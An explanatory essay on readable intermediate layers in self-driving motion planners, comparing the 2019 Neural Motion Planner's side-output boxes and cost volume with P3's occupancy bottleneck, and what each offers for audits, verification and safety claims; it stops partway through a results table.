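# Readable intermediate representations in self-driving planners, and what they add to safety claims

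## What is a readable intermediate representation, and what would it mean to audit or verify a planner?

A self-driving car has to turn sensor measurements into a path, which is a series of timed positions to occupy over the next few seconds. The software that chooses the path is the planner. Anything the system computes between the sensor measurements and the path is an intermediate representation. Most of these are long arrays of numbers, in a format learned during training, that nobody can interpret by looking at them. In a readable representation, each part has a stated meaning in the world. For example, a rectangle might represent a van, or a square of road might be assigned a 30 per cent chance of containing a cyclist two seconds from now.

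After a collision, people will ask why the car acted as it did, and *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to build planners with readable layers. Whether such a layer explains the car's behavior depends on how it connects to the planned path, and that connection differs between systems that would look the same on a dashboard screen.

### A cyclist behind a van

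Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second down a street with parked vehicles along one side, and a cyclist is about to ride out from behind a stationary van 20 metres ahead. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the conventional division of driving into perception, prediction, motion planning and control.

Perception estimates where other road users are and how they are moving. The main sensor in both of these systems is lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The van blocks the laser at first, then a few points come back from the bicycle's front wheel. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, since they may stay close to the parked cars or move across the lane. Planning compares the options (hold speed, brake, ease left) and picks a path, which control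 turns into steering, throttle and braking. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 10 of the 20 metres, and every half-second before the cyclist enters the record uses up 5 more.

The car also carries a high-definition map, a stored and very detailed record of the street's fixed features. Zeng and colleagues' map includes the positions of lanes and stop signs and the type of each lane boundary. In this scene, the map shows that the line on the left is dashed, so the car may cross it. The van and the cyclist are not on the map, so the car has to detect them with its sensors.

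Engineers can represent the scene in several ways, one of which is a list of boxes with forecast paths. The van gets a rectangle with a position, size and heading, plus a series of identical future positions. The cyclist isn't listed until the detector's confidence passes a threshold, which engineers set high enough to keep out phantom objects. Sadat and colleagues object to this step on safety grounds, because a real object that falls just below the threshold is missing from every later stage. This could easily happen to a cyclist when only a wheel is visible from behind the van.

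A semantic map labels each patch of ground, seen from above, as road, crossing, vehicle, cyclist and so on. It would show a van-shaped patch and, a moment later, a small cyclist-shaped one. A basic semantic map is a snapshot, so it doesn't show where the cyclist is heading.

An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability that something is there. Semantic occupancy does this separately for each class of road user and each future moment. Sadat and colleagues use cells 0.4 metres wide and eleven moments spread over five seconds. The half-seen wheel would appear as a faint patch of cyclist probability that spreads forward and sideways at later moments. Sadat and colleagues also include a category for road users who are completely hidden, so the ground behind the van can carry some probability before any laser points come back from there. The grid doesn't represent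 individuals, so a forked patch of probability could be one cyclist with two possible routes or two cyclists with one each.

Even a correct record can leave out what matters. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares a motorway with a street where a school bus is waiting and lessons have just ended. A map of free space looks much the same for both, but on the street children may step out between parked vehicles, and the legal speed may be too fast.

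### Three designs

The simplest way to build the whole system is to train its modules separately. One team trains perception on a perception score, another trains prediction, and the modules pass their outputs through a fixed interface, such as the list of boxes. Ullrich and colleagues report that modular architectures are still the most common. They note that fixed interfaces let engineers check each module independently and replace one without rechecking the entire system, as long as each module meets its specification. They also expect this approach to reach a limit as prediction, planning and perception increasingly feed back into one another, because the loop as a whole can misbehave even when every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

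Training the parts of the system separately also reduces driving quality, because a better detection score need not mean better driving. Zeng and colleagues note that the usual score gives every road user equal weight, although a cyclist 20 metres ahead matters far more than a parked car at the end of the street.

The second design addresses this problem by keeping the readable interface and training the modules together through it. The representation must be differentiable, meaning that the training software can calculate how a small change in, say, a cell's occupancy changes a path's score. When the planner picks a bad path past the van, training sends the correction back through the occupancy grid and adjusts the perception network as well. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls such designs "modular end-to-end".

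A direct policy uses one network to map sensor data to a path or to steering and throttle, with no readable interface in between. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace this approach from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which did the same from a front camera on real roads. If the cyclist changes the steering in such a system, it does so through features that have no labels. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that without intermediate outputs it is difficult to find where an error began or why the system made a decision.

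Much of this training starts from recordings of human drivers. In imitation learning, which can be used with all three designs, a network learns to reproduce what an expert did. Given the lidar data and the map at one moment, it should output the path that the human then drove. The recordings need no separate labelling, because each one already includes that path. The weakness of this method is that errors compound. Recordings show the street from the places where competent drivers put their cars, so a network that drifts half a metre off meets views it has hardly seen, makes a larger mistake and drifts further. Recordings of the van scene would include plenty of drivers who eased left in good time and very few who were already beside the bumper, going too fast, when the wheel appeared.

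Writers use "end-to-end" in different senses. Some reserve it for the direct policy, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) does when it describes a single learned module replacing all the others. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and count a system as end-to-end if its final training objective is a driving action or a plan, whatever its internal structure. A system with an explicit occupancy grid can therefore qualify. Their definition is more useful because it separates how far the error signal reaches in training from whether the system has a readable layer.

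### On the route to the plan, or beside it

A readable layer does not by itself show that the planner uses what the layer displays. Two cars might both show a box around a cyclist on their screens. In one, the boxes are all the planner receives about other road users. In the other, a shared network computes unlabelled features, from which one branch draws the boxes and another plans the path. The second car could display the cyclist and still drive as if the road were clear. Sadat and colleagues criticise the Neural Motion Planner (Zeng and colleagues, 2019) on these grounds, arguing that because detection and planning sit in separate branches, the planner might not use what the detector finds. Their argument is based on the system's architecture, and how often this happens would have to be measured.

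In the first car, the readable layer is a bottleneck, so sensor data about other road users can affect the plan only through that layer. In the second car, it is a side output that the plan need not use. The bottleneck applies only to data about other road users; the lane map, the intended route and the car's own speed may reach the planner in other ways. If the layer is blank where the cyclist is, the planner has no other source of information about the cyclist. But even if the layer shows the cyclist, the planner may not respond, since training could leave the weight on the cyclist layer close to zero.

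Published descriptions do not always make clear which kind a system has. Ullrich and colleagues observe that some designs keep machine-readable features inside and branch off readable versions for people, while others put readable interfaces between the functions. Guan and colleagues instead distinguish readable outputs that exist only in training from those that remain visible when the car drives. This distinction is useful because a detection branch that engineers remove before deployment leaves nothing to read on the road. But a side output can remain visible while the car drives and still have no effect on the plan.

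Explanations produced after the fact are different from readable intermediate representations. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey the main types. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A counterfactual explanation shows how changing the input changes the output. For example, removing a pedestrian from the image might change "stop" to "go". *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks the network's hidden features down into a small number of recognisable concepts and links those to the scores of candidate paths. Such methods are attractive largely because researchers can apply them to a direct policy. However, they rely on a separate computation that can misdescribe the planner's own, whereas a bottleneck contains the information the planner actually had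 to work with, even if that information is wrong about the street.

Atakishiyev and colleagues classify auxiliary information, such as a semantic map of the scene, as an "intrinsic" explanation, the category for systems that are interpretable by design. That label is generous when the planner does not use the map to produce its plan. The map then has the same weakness as an after-the-fact explanation, because somebody still has to show that it matches what determined the car's behavior.

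### Audit, verification and safety claims

Suppose the car clips the cyclist. An audit is an attempt to find out why the system did something and whether it would do it again. With a log of a bottleneck, the auditor can start by looking for the cyclist. If no cyclist appears, the auditor would suspect perception. If the cyclist appears but is forecast to ride safely along the kerb, the auditor would suspect prediction, and if the forecast was right but the planner chose a path through it anyway, planning. Atakishiyev and colleagues say a general advantage of modular designs is that engineers can easily identify the origin of an error. This reasoning works less well for a side output, because a box in the log doesn't show what information the path branch had. Joint training makes the diagnosis harder even with a bottleneck. Guan and colleagues warn that failures are hard to localise when one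 objective has shaped the entire stack.

Verification means showing that a stated property holds over a stated range of conditions. For example, an engineer might want to show that, at speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road, the planner never selects a path through a cell whose cyclist probability exceeds 5 per cent if a path that avoids all such cells is available. A thousand test runs can support that statement, but a proof would cover every case in the range. The readable layer makes the property easier to state because "cell" and "cyclist probability" have definitions, whereas for a direct policy the engineer would have to define a cyclist in terms of raw laser points. Such a proof concerns the grid, so its guarantee applies to the street only as far as the grid is right. Guan and colleagues judge formal verification of end-to-end driving to be much less developed than testing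 on benchmarks.

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as carrying passengers by day in one city, and a company has to take responsibility for that statement. Audits, proofs and test results can all be evidence for the claim. A safety case is the structured argument that explains how the evidence supports it.

Whether readability helps depends on whether the goal is for an auditor to locate a fault, an engineer to prove a property, or a company to defend a safety claim. The answer may well differ between these goals for the same car. A good log can make faults easy to find even when nobody can prove anything about the system, and a flawless proof about the planner doesn't rule out a perception network that misses cyclists at dusk.

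### How researchers score a planner

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the planner a recording up to some moment, then compare the path it proposes with what happened next. The proposal can't change the recording, so a recorded cyclist rides on exactly as before. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect what happens next. For example, Sadat and colleagues give their planner simulated lidar data, let the car follow the resulting path for a tenth of a second, then simulate new data and plan again, repeating this for 15 seconds. Only closed-loop tests expose compounding error, but their results depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real street.

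The two recurring measures are distance to the human path and collision rate. Distance to the human path, often written L2, is the straight-line distance in metres between where the planner would put the car at a given moment and where the human driver had it. In an open-loop test, collision rate is the percentage of proposed paths that overlap another road user's recorded position up to a given time. In Sadat and colleagues' closed-loop test, it is the percentage of simulated runs that contain a collision, so the open-loop and closed-loop rates are not comparable.

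Closeness to the human path can be a poor measure of safety. Zeng and colleagues ran an open-loop comparison that included a direct imitator, which used the same lidar and map inputs as their own planner, and a crude predictor, which used only the car's own past positions.

| Method | Distance to human path at 3 s | Collision rate up to 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Own past positions only | 2.03 m | 1.81% |
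| Direct imitator | 1.92 m | 1.72% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 2.35 m | 0.78% |

The predictor with no view of the road stayed closer to the human path than the Neural Motion Planner did, but collided more than twice as often. Zeng and colleagues attribute the short distances to training, since both baselines directly optimise distance to the human path. They add that the recorded path is only one of many a human might have driven. A driver who passed a van on the left could as reasonably have braked behind it, but a planner that braked would score worse on distance.

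## How does the Neural Motion Planner of 2019 choose a path?

The Neural Motion Planner assigns a cost to every place the car could be over the next three seconds, generates a set of paths the car could physically drive, and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Zeng and colleagues presented it in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The system also draws boxes around other vehicles and forecasts where they will go. Zeng and colleagues call it interpretable because of these boxes and because people can view the costs as a map.

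### From laser sweeps to costs

The input starts with ten lidar sweeps, taken a tenth of a second apart. They cover 70.4 metres ahead of and behind the car, and 40 metres to each side. The software divides this region into blocks 20 centimetres across and marks which blocks contain a laser point. With a second of history, the network can distinguish a parked van, whose points stay in place, from one that is pulling out.

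The planner receives the stored map in the same format. *End-To-End Interpretable Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2020), Uber's patent application for the design, lists the map's layers as roads, intersections, lanes, lane boundaries and traffic lights. Each layer is converted into a separate picture on the same ground plan, a process called rasterising.

A large network, the backbone, turns the laser data and the map into a grid of unlabelled features. Two smaller networks, called heads, then process those features separately.

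The first head produces the boxes. At every location, it considers several template boxes of different sizes, proportions and orientations. It estimates the probability that each one contains a vehicle and adjusts the box's position, size and heading for the present and each future moment. The training labels for this head cover only vehicles, so in the street scene from the previous section, the van would get a box but the cyclist would not, even if the laser picked them up clearly.

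The second head produces the cost volume, a stack of grids with one for each half-second up to three seconds ahead. Each cell holds a number, and a lower number means a better place for the car to be at that moment.

### Picking the cheapest candidate

The planner selects a path $s^{*}$ from a set of candidates $S$ with this rule:

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s \in S} \sum_{t} c^{t}(s^{t})$$

Here $s^{t}$ is the position of candidate $s$ at moment $t$, and $c^{t}$ is the cost grid for that moment. The planner adds up one cost per moment for each candidate and picks the candidate with the smallest total. Sadat and colleagues note that it checks only the cell under the car's centre. The costs therefore have to be high for some distance around the van as well as on it, or the car's wing could hit the van's bumper even when the car's centre stays clear.

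The candidate paths come from a simple model of steering. Half are straight lines, a quarter are arcs of circles, and a quarter are clothoids. A clothoid is a curve whose curvature changes in proportion to the distance travelled, roughly the path a car follows when its driver turns the wheel at a steady rate. The sampler draws the clothoid's scale at random between 6 and 80 metres and starts the path at the point on the curve that matches the car's current steering angle.

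Each candidate also has one constant acceleration, between −5 and +5 metres per second squared. For the car approaching the van at 10 metres per second, the path with the hardest braking stops after 10 metres, and the path at constant speed ends after 30 metres. No candidate brakes for a second and then speeds up again, or swings out around the van and back into its lane. Zeng and colleagues consider a single curve segment sufficient for such a short plan.

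### Training costs that nobody can label

People can't label the correct cost of a patch of road the way they can label the position of a van, and the recordings contain only the path that a human drove. Picking the lowest-cost item from a list is also not differentiable, as Sadat and colleagues mention for their own planner, so training can't send a correction back through that step.

Zeng and colleagues use max-margin training, which Sadat and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this method aims to give the demonstrated path a lower cost than the alternatives, by a margin that is larger for worse alternatives. The 2006 version calculated the cost as a weighted sum of features of the path, whereas in the Neural Motion Planner a deep network produces the cost directly from the sensor data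 and the map.

For each recorded example, the software samples $N$ alternatives to the human's path and computes this loss, which training then reduces:

$$L_{\text{planning}} = \max_{1 \le i \le N} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\!\left(0,\; d_{i,t} + \gamma_{i,t} - (c_{i,t} - h_t)\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the cost of the human's position at moment $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the cost of alternative $i$'s position. The distance term $d_{i,t}$ is the distance in metres between those positions. The rule-violation term $\gamma_{i,t}$ is a fixed penalty that applies only if the alternative breaks a traffic rule at that moment, for example by moving at a red light or colliding with another vehicle. The inner maximum turns negative values into zero, so an alternative whose cost is already high enough adds nothing.

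A made-up example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose that two seconds into the recording, the human's position has a cost of 3. One alternative is two metres to the right, inside the van, and another is two metres to the left, on clear road. Both currently have a cost of 4. Without a penalty, each contributes 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the training treats hitting the van and driving on clear road as equally bad. With a penalty of 10 for collisions, the path into the van contributes 11 and the other still contributes 1. *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (Khurana, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar pair of paths to explain why distance from the human's path is not enough.

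Because the loss takes the maximum over the alternatives, only the worst one counts for each example. Zeng and colleagues apply the inner maximum to each moment separately so that one moment can't dominate the loss. To make early training easier, they give 80 per cent of the alternatives a starting state that the car was not in, such as a random speed.

The system learns to predict the boxes and to plan at the same time. Its total loss is the box head's error plus a weighted planning loss, and both terms update the shared backbone. According to the patent application, learning from the planning loss alone may be slow and difficult because a recorded path covers only a small part of the surrounding space.

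Later planners kept parts of this method. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) also uses a learned cost map but trains it by classification, raising the probability of the human's path among a fixed set of templates. *QuAD* (2024) keeps max-margin training, with a distance margin and a collision margin. However, it first trains a readable occupancy model, then freezes it so that planning errors cannot change what its outputs mean.

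### The open-loop results

The data came from several North American cities and contained 6,500 scenarios, with about 1.4 million frames. Zeng and colleagues trained on 5,000 scenarios, validated on 500 and tested on 1,000. They compared their planner with the direct imitator, a rule that follows the car ahead, and a planner with a hand-made cost. The hand-made version used the same path sampler but set the cost to 0 on any road the car could take, 255 inside the boxes of detected vehicles, and 100 everywhere else.

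| Method | Collisions up to 2 s | Collisions up to 2.5 s | Collisions up to 3 s | Crossed a solid yellow line, up to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 0.55% | 1.04% | 1.72% | 5.38% |
| Following the car ahead | 0.53% | 1.18% | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Hand-made cost from detections | 0.22% | 0.79% | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 0.09% | 0.33% | 0.78% | 2.99% |

These collisions involve other vehicles only, so the figures give no information about cyclists or pedestrians.

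The hand-made planner is the only one of the four in which all information about other vehicles must pass through detected boxes. The gap between 2.21 and 0.78 per cent is still poor evidence that this readable layer does harm, because the planner's cost function is so crude. It scores all clear road the same, so the planner does not favour two metres of clearance over ten centimetres. Even so, the planner collides less often than direct imitation up to 2.5 seconds.

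*DSDNet* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same first author, offers a fairer comparison. It includes a planner that learns its costs but takes forecasts of other vehicles as input. This planner has a collision rate of 0.83 per cent at three seconds, against 0.78 for the Neural Motion Planner, and it does better than the Neural Motion Planner in Sadat and colleagues' later retest on other recordings. Most of the hand-made planner's disadvantage therefore seems to come from its fixed costs rather than its use of boxes.

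Direct imitation stays closer to the human path because it is trained only to reduce that distance, but this can favour compromises that no driver would choose. Suppose half of all drivers pass the van two metres to the left and half stay in line behind it. A network trained to minimise squared distance gets its lowest average error from a path one metre to the left, which may well clip the van. The Neural Motion Planner must choose one of its candidate paths, so when the driver in the recording chose differently, its error is the full distance between the two paths.

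Small differences in speed also add up. If two paths differ in acceleration by only 0.1 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice, they are 0.45 metres apart after three seconds. That is slightly more than the 0.43 metres that separate the two methods.

### What lowered the collision rate

Zeng and colleagues also ran an ablation, retraining the system with parts of the training removed. Three of the versions, all using ten laser sweeps, are relevant to whether the readable output made the planner safer.

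| Training | Detection score | Collisions up to 2 s | Collisions up to 3 s | Crossed a solid yellow line, up to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only, no rule penalty | none | 0.23% | 1.42% | 3.85% |
| Planning and boxes, no rule penalty | 81.1 | 0.29% | 1.40% | 3.26% |
| Planning and boxes, with rule penalty | 81.1 | 0.09% | 0.78% | 2.99% |

The detection score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the system misses vehicles or reports ones that aren't there. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70 per cent of the area the two cover together.

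Training the network to draw boxes barely changed the collision rate at three seconds and slightly raised it at two seconds. Both changes could be due to chance, because the table gives only one result per version and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. Box training reduced line crossings, perhaps because it generally improved the shared features. Adding the rule penalty then cut collisions at three seconds by 44 per cent.

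The last two versions have the same detection score, and their forecasts of other vehicles are off by 1.30 and 1.31 metres at three seconds. Yet one planned nearly twice as many collisions as the other, so someone comparing only their detections and forecasts could not tell which planner was safer.

This result counts against the idea that a planner becomes safer just because it also learns to produce something readable. Box training may still be useful, however. Zeng and colleagues did not report a version with the penalty but without box training, so the penalty may work well only when the backbone has already learned to locate vehicles. The penalty covers several kinds of rule violation, and the ablation doesn't separate collisions from the rest.

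The ablation also doesn't test a planner that has to use its boxes. The DSDNet experiments come closer, because Zeng and colleagues added a cost for paths that would collide with the forecast positions of other vehicles. Collisions fell from 0.60 per cent without forecasts to 0.45 per cent with the single most likely forecast for each vehicle, and to 0.26 per cent with several weighted forecasts. Another part of DSDNet's cost still comes straight from the unlabelled features, so it is not a full bottleneck either. But the comparison suggests that forecasts help when the planner uses them to choose a path.

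The rule penalty depends on readable information, but only during training, when the software uses labelled vehicle positions to determine which alternative paths would have collided. Khurana and colleagues note that such labels are expensive and describe a substitute that penalises paths that leave the free space observed in later laser sweeps. With that substitute, a planner could be trained with a safety penalty without anyone labelling vehicle positions.

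### The boxes are a side output

The planning rule does not use the boxes, so deleting the box head from the finished system would leave every planned path unchanged. The patent application describes two branches that take the same features as input, one producing the boxes and forecasts and the other producing the cost volume.

The cost volume may assign a low cost to the van's location even when the box head detects the van with 99 per cent confidence, and the lowest-cost path may then go straight through the box. Training makes this less likely, because both heads learn from the same recordings and the penalty raises the cost of hitting labelled vehicles, but it can't guarantee that the heads will agree on a new street. The DSDNet paper acknowledges that the earlier planner learns detection and prediction but doesn't explicitly condition on them when it plans, which is also Sadat and colleagues'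 main criticism.

Zeng and colleagues measured collisions against the labelled positions of other vehicles, so the 0.78 per cent includes both paths through vehicles that the box head had found and paths through vehicles it had missed. An auditor would want to know how many there were of each, because only the first kind reveals a disagreement between the heads. Comparing the system's own boxes with its paths over the existing test set would give these counts without any new driving.

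A disagreement between the forecasts and the cost volume would not always be a fault. The box head gives each detected vehicle one forecast, while the cost volume can assign high costs to several places at once. If a van might pull out or stay parked, its forecast may show it parked while high costs also keep the car out of the space in front of it. The log would then show the car avoiding apparently empty road for a good reason that the boxes don't show.

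### What a reader can learn from the cost volume

The cost volume, unlike the boxes, determines the path. Given the same candidates, the same costs always produce the same choice. However, the costs are hard to interpret. According to the patent application, a lower cost may indicate a lower likelihood of collision, but the training doesn't make the costs into probabilities.

The loss compares the cost of the human's position with the cost of each alternative at the same moment, so adding 50 to every cell in the grid for one moment doesn't change it. Every candidate path's total also rises by 50, so the planner still chooses the same path. A cost of 7 in some cell therefore has no meaning by itself, and only comparisons between cells at the same moment, or between whole paths, are informative.

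High costs can also have different causes. The distance term raises the cost of places where the human didn't go, and the penalty raises the cost of places where going would break a rule. A high-cost patch to the left of the van could reflect an oncoming car, a solid line, or just the habits of the drivers in the recordings. Once an alternative's cost is high enough to satisfy the margin, the loss no longer raises or lowers it, so a very high cost doesn't necessarily mark a worse place than a fairly high one.

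People can still learn something from the cost volume. Two low-cost corridors show that the system had two acceptable options, such as passing the van and waiting behind it. After a collision, an auditor could compare the chosen path with a braking path and find the half-second at which braking began to have the higher cost. The auditor couldn't tell from the costs whether the network had missed the van or had detected it and misjudged the gap, so the cost volume doesn't meet the previous section's definition of a readable representation.

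### The evidence for interpretability

Zeng and colleagues argue that interpretability matters because it can help people understand failures. To support their claim that the planner is interpretable, they present detection scores, forecast errors and pictures. Their detection score is 81.1, compared with 78.8 for PIXOR, the best of the other detectors on that measure, although the test leaves out vehicles that no laser point had hit. Their forecasts of other vehicles' positions are off by an average of 1.31 metres after three seconds, compared with 1.52 metres for IntentNet, an earlier forecasting system. The pictures overlay boxes, forecasts and costs on scenes showing a choice between several paths, lane-following in heavy traffic, and collision avoidance.

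These results show that the boxes describe the street accurately, which they must do to be useful to an auditor. The results don't show whether the boxes explain the path. Even for planners that do use forecasts, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate forecasts in open-loop tests did not always lead to better driving in closed-loop tests. Zeng and colleagues also did not test whether the boxes and cost maps helped engineers find the causes of failures faster or more often.

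## How does Perceive, Predict, and Plan tie the path to predicted occupancy?

Perceive, Predict, and Plan (P3), which Sadat and colleagues presented in 2020, penalizes a path for crossing ground that the system predicts another road user will occupy. They designed it in response to the 2019 Neural Motion Planner, whose planning branch can fail to account for vehicles that its detection branch has found. P3 has no separate planning branch. Its network predicts maps of occupied ground, and the planner uses those maps to score each candidate path.

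### What a detector throws away

Forcing the planner to use the detector's boxes would also have stopped it from ignoring them. Sadat and colleagues reject this option because a detector can remove real objects in either of the two steps it uses to filter its candidate boxes. It first deletes boxes whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Then, where several boxes overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others, a step called non-maximum suppression. For example, two children walking close together may produce overlapping boxes, and the second step may then delete one child's box.

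Sadat and colleagues report that companies add a second, fail-safe system to catch what perception misses. Engineers train that system separately, and when the two disagree it is hard to decide which to trust.

Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self-Driving*, add that limited computing time makes the problem worse. Forecasting takes longer with every object on the list, so engineers keep the list short, which leaves out more real objects. They consider joint training only a partial remedy because, although it can help carry uncertainty from one stage to the next, any method built on a finite list of objects has to leave some candidates out.

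### The occupancy layers

P3 predicts semantic occupancy directly from ten lidar sweeps and the stored map, without first making a list of detected objects. The predictions cover an area 140 metres long and 80 metres wide around the car, divided into 70,000 cells that are each 0.4 metres across. P3 makes a prediction for each cell at eleven moments from now to five seconds ahead, which gives 770,000 probabilities for each kind of road user.

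The three main classes are vehicles, pedestrians, and bicycles with their riders. P3 further divides vehicles according to the self-driving car's planned route: oncoming, on a conflicting path, on the same route, stationary, and others. Sadat and colleagues want the planner to learn a different cost for each, because a parked car needs less clearance than a fast one in a lane that crosses the route. They don't subdivide pedestrians and cyclists because the self-driving car should be careful around them whatever they are doing.

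Each main class also has a category for road users who are completely hidden and one for "not occupied". The probabilities within a class add up to 1 in every cell. The classes are independent of one another because road users of different classes can occupy the same cell, as when a pedestrian climbs out of a car. In the street scene with the van, a cell beside the bumper might have a 95 per cent chance of a stationary vehicle. In the bicycle layers, the same cell might have a 10 per cent chance of a visible cyclist, a 15 per cent chance of a hidden one and a 75 per cent chance of none.

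The network predicts the moments in order, using this update:

$$l^{t,c} = l^{t-1,c} + U^{t}_{\theta}\!\left(F_{\text{occ}} \,\|\, I(l^{0:t-1,c})\right)$$

Here $l^{t,c}$ is the grid of raw scores for class $c$ at moment $t$, which a final step converts into probabilities. $F_{\text{occ}}$ is a grid of unlabelled features computed from the lidar and the map, and $I(l^{0:t-1,c})$ contains all earlier score grids, resampled to match those features. The symbol $\|$ denotes stacking the two together, and $U^{t}_{\theta}$ is a small network that turns the stack into a correction. The grid for 2.5 seconds ahead is therefore the grid for 2 seconds ahead plus a correction, so a patch of cyclist probability tends to move smoothly. Sadat and colleagues observed that these smoother predictions also led to safer plans than those from a version without the step-by-step update.

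### What reaches the planner

The planner receives the occupancy predictions, the stored map, the intended route, the state of the traffic lights, and the car's own position and motion. It does not receive the lidar data or the unlabelled features. The map contains only fixed features of the street, so the sensors' measurements of other road users, such as cyclists, can affect the path only through the occupancy layers.

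If an engineer set every occupancy probability to zero, P3 would still keep to its lane, obey the speed limit and stop at red lights, but it would drive as if nobody else were on the road. The 2019 planner's paths don't depend on its boxes in this way.

The bottleneck also excludes objects that have no layer. P3's layers cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a ladder lying in the lane can affect the path only if the network misclassifies it as one of those. A planner that works from a list of objects can include a catch-all category. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes such a planner, whose obstacle cost applies to "unknown objects" as well as to vehicles and people.

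The vehicle subclasses can also matter more than they appear to in a picture. In one of P3's example scenes, the network classifies a car in a left-turn lane as "others", which Sadat and colleagues describe as not relevant to the planner. If the network wrongly put a car in that subclass, the car might appear clearly on the map but have little effect on the path.

### The price of an uncertain pedestrian

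P3 generates candidate paths from the shape of the lanes. It combines a range of speed profiles, such as stopping or holding speed, with a range of sideways movements, each of which ends back on the centre of a lane. Unlike the 2019 planner's single curves, these candidates include one that swings out around the van and returns to the lane. The planner then picks the candidate with the lowest total cost. Part of that total covers traffic rules, comfort and progress, and the rest is the safety cost:

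$$\text{safety cost} = \sum_{t,c} \left( a_c\, p_{c,t} + b_c\, q_{c,t}\, v_t \right)$$

The planner sums this expression over every moment $t$ and every class $c$ of road user. $p_{c,t}$ is the highest probability of that class in any cell under the car's body, $q_{c,t}$ is the highest probability under the body and a safety margin around it, and $v_t$ is the car's speed. The first term penalizes driving over ground that may be occupied, and the second penalizes driving fast close to it. The weights $a_c$ and $b_c$ are learned in training.

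An example with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1 in a cell on the car's path. The weight for overlap is 20 and the weight for speed within the margin is 2, and for simplicity only one moment counts. If the car drives on at 10 metres per second, its body covers the cell:

$$20 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 4$$

If the car slows to 4 metres per second and stops short, only its safety margin touches the cell, which costs 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. Braking also carries a discomfort cost of 2, so the total is 2.8 and the car slows down.

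Now suppose the planner uses a detector that drops objects with a confidence below 0.3. The detector drops the pedestrian, so the penalty is 0 for driving on and 2 for slowing, and the car drives on.

P3 still has a probability threshold below which it doesn't react, but the threshold depends on the options available. With these weights, driving on has a cost of 40 times the pedestrian's probability, and slowing has a cost of 8 times the probability plus 2. The car therefore slows for any probability above 6.25 per cent. If gentler braking were enough, with a discomfort cost of 0.5, it would slow for any probability above about 1.6 per cent. A detector applies the same threshold whether the planner could avoid the pedestrian by braking lightly or only by making an emergency stop.

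Faint false patches of predicted occupancy can also slow the car. Sadat and colleagues measured how far each planner's paths advanced along the route and found little sign of excessive caution. P3 scored 27.6, against 28.0 for a planner using detected objects.

The update rule in training multiplies each weight by a positive number, so every weight stays positive. Raising the probability in a cell therefore can't lower the cost of a path through it. But a weight can become very small, and the other costs can outweigh the safety cost. If the discomfort cost in the example were 5 instead of 2, the car would drive on.

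Sadat and colleagues call it conservative to use the highest probability under the car. This is more cautious than using the average, but it can understate the danger when a pedestrian's position is uncertain. If a pedestrian is certain to step in front of the car, at one of ten equally likely spots that don't overlap, each spot has a probability of 0.1. The planner then uses 0.1 as the probability of a collision that is certain.

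### Training the map and the planner together

P3 learns from two losses. One compares the predicted occupancy with the labelled positions of road users. The other is a max-margin loss on the candidate paths, like the one in the 2019 planner.

Suppose the planner gives too small a penalty to a candidate path that would hit the van. Training can correct this by increasing the weight for stationary vehicles, or by changing the perception network so that it predicts higher occupancy where the van is.

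Letting planning errors change the perception network could make its occupancy maps harder to interpret, because the network might learn to mark empty ground as occupied when human drivers avoid it. The occupancy labels help prevent this, and Sadat and colleagues multiply the planning loss by 0.001 before adding it to the occupancy loss. They also scale down the corrections that pass from the planner to perception, although their stated reason is to keep training stable. They compare joint and separate training only on driving measures, so their results don't show whether joint training made the occupancy maps more or less accurate.

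The way P3 selects training cells also affects what its probabilities mean. Because most ground is empty, P3 trains the network on ten empty cells for every occupied one, choosing the empty cells that the network gets most wrong. Occupied cells are therefore much more common in training than on a real street, so a predicted 0.1 need not mean that one in ten such cells will be occupied.

### Results on recorded drives

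Sadat, Casas and colleagues compared P3 with four other planners in an open-loop test. Their data consisted of 25-second recordings of careful human driving in cities, with 6,100 for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. The separately trained planner in the table is the 2019 design by Sadat, Ren and colleagues, which calculates readable costs from detected objects and their forecast paths.

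| Planner | Information about other road users | Collisions up to 3 s | Collisions up to 5 s | Distance to human path at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | Unlabelled features | 4.33% | 12.29% | 3.37 m |
| Following the car ahead | Measured state of that car | 2.00% | 8.73% | 5.16 m |
| Neural Motion Planner | Unlabelled features | 0.72% | 5.22% | 5.61 m |
| Separately trained modules | Detected objects and forecast paths | 0.40% | 2.94% | 3.80 m |
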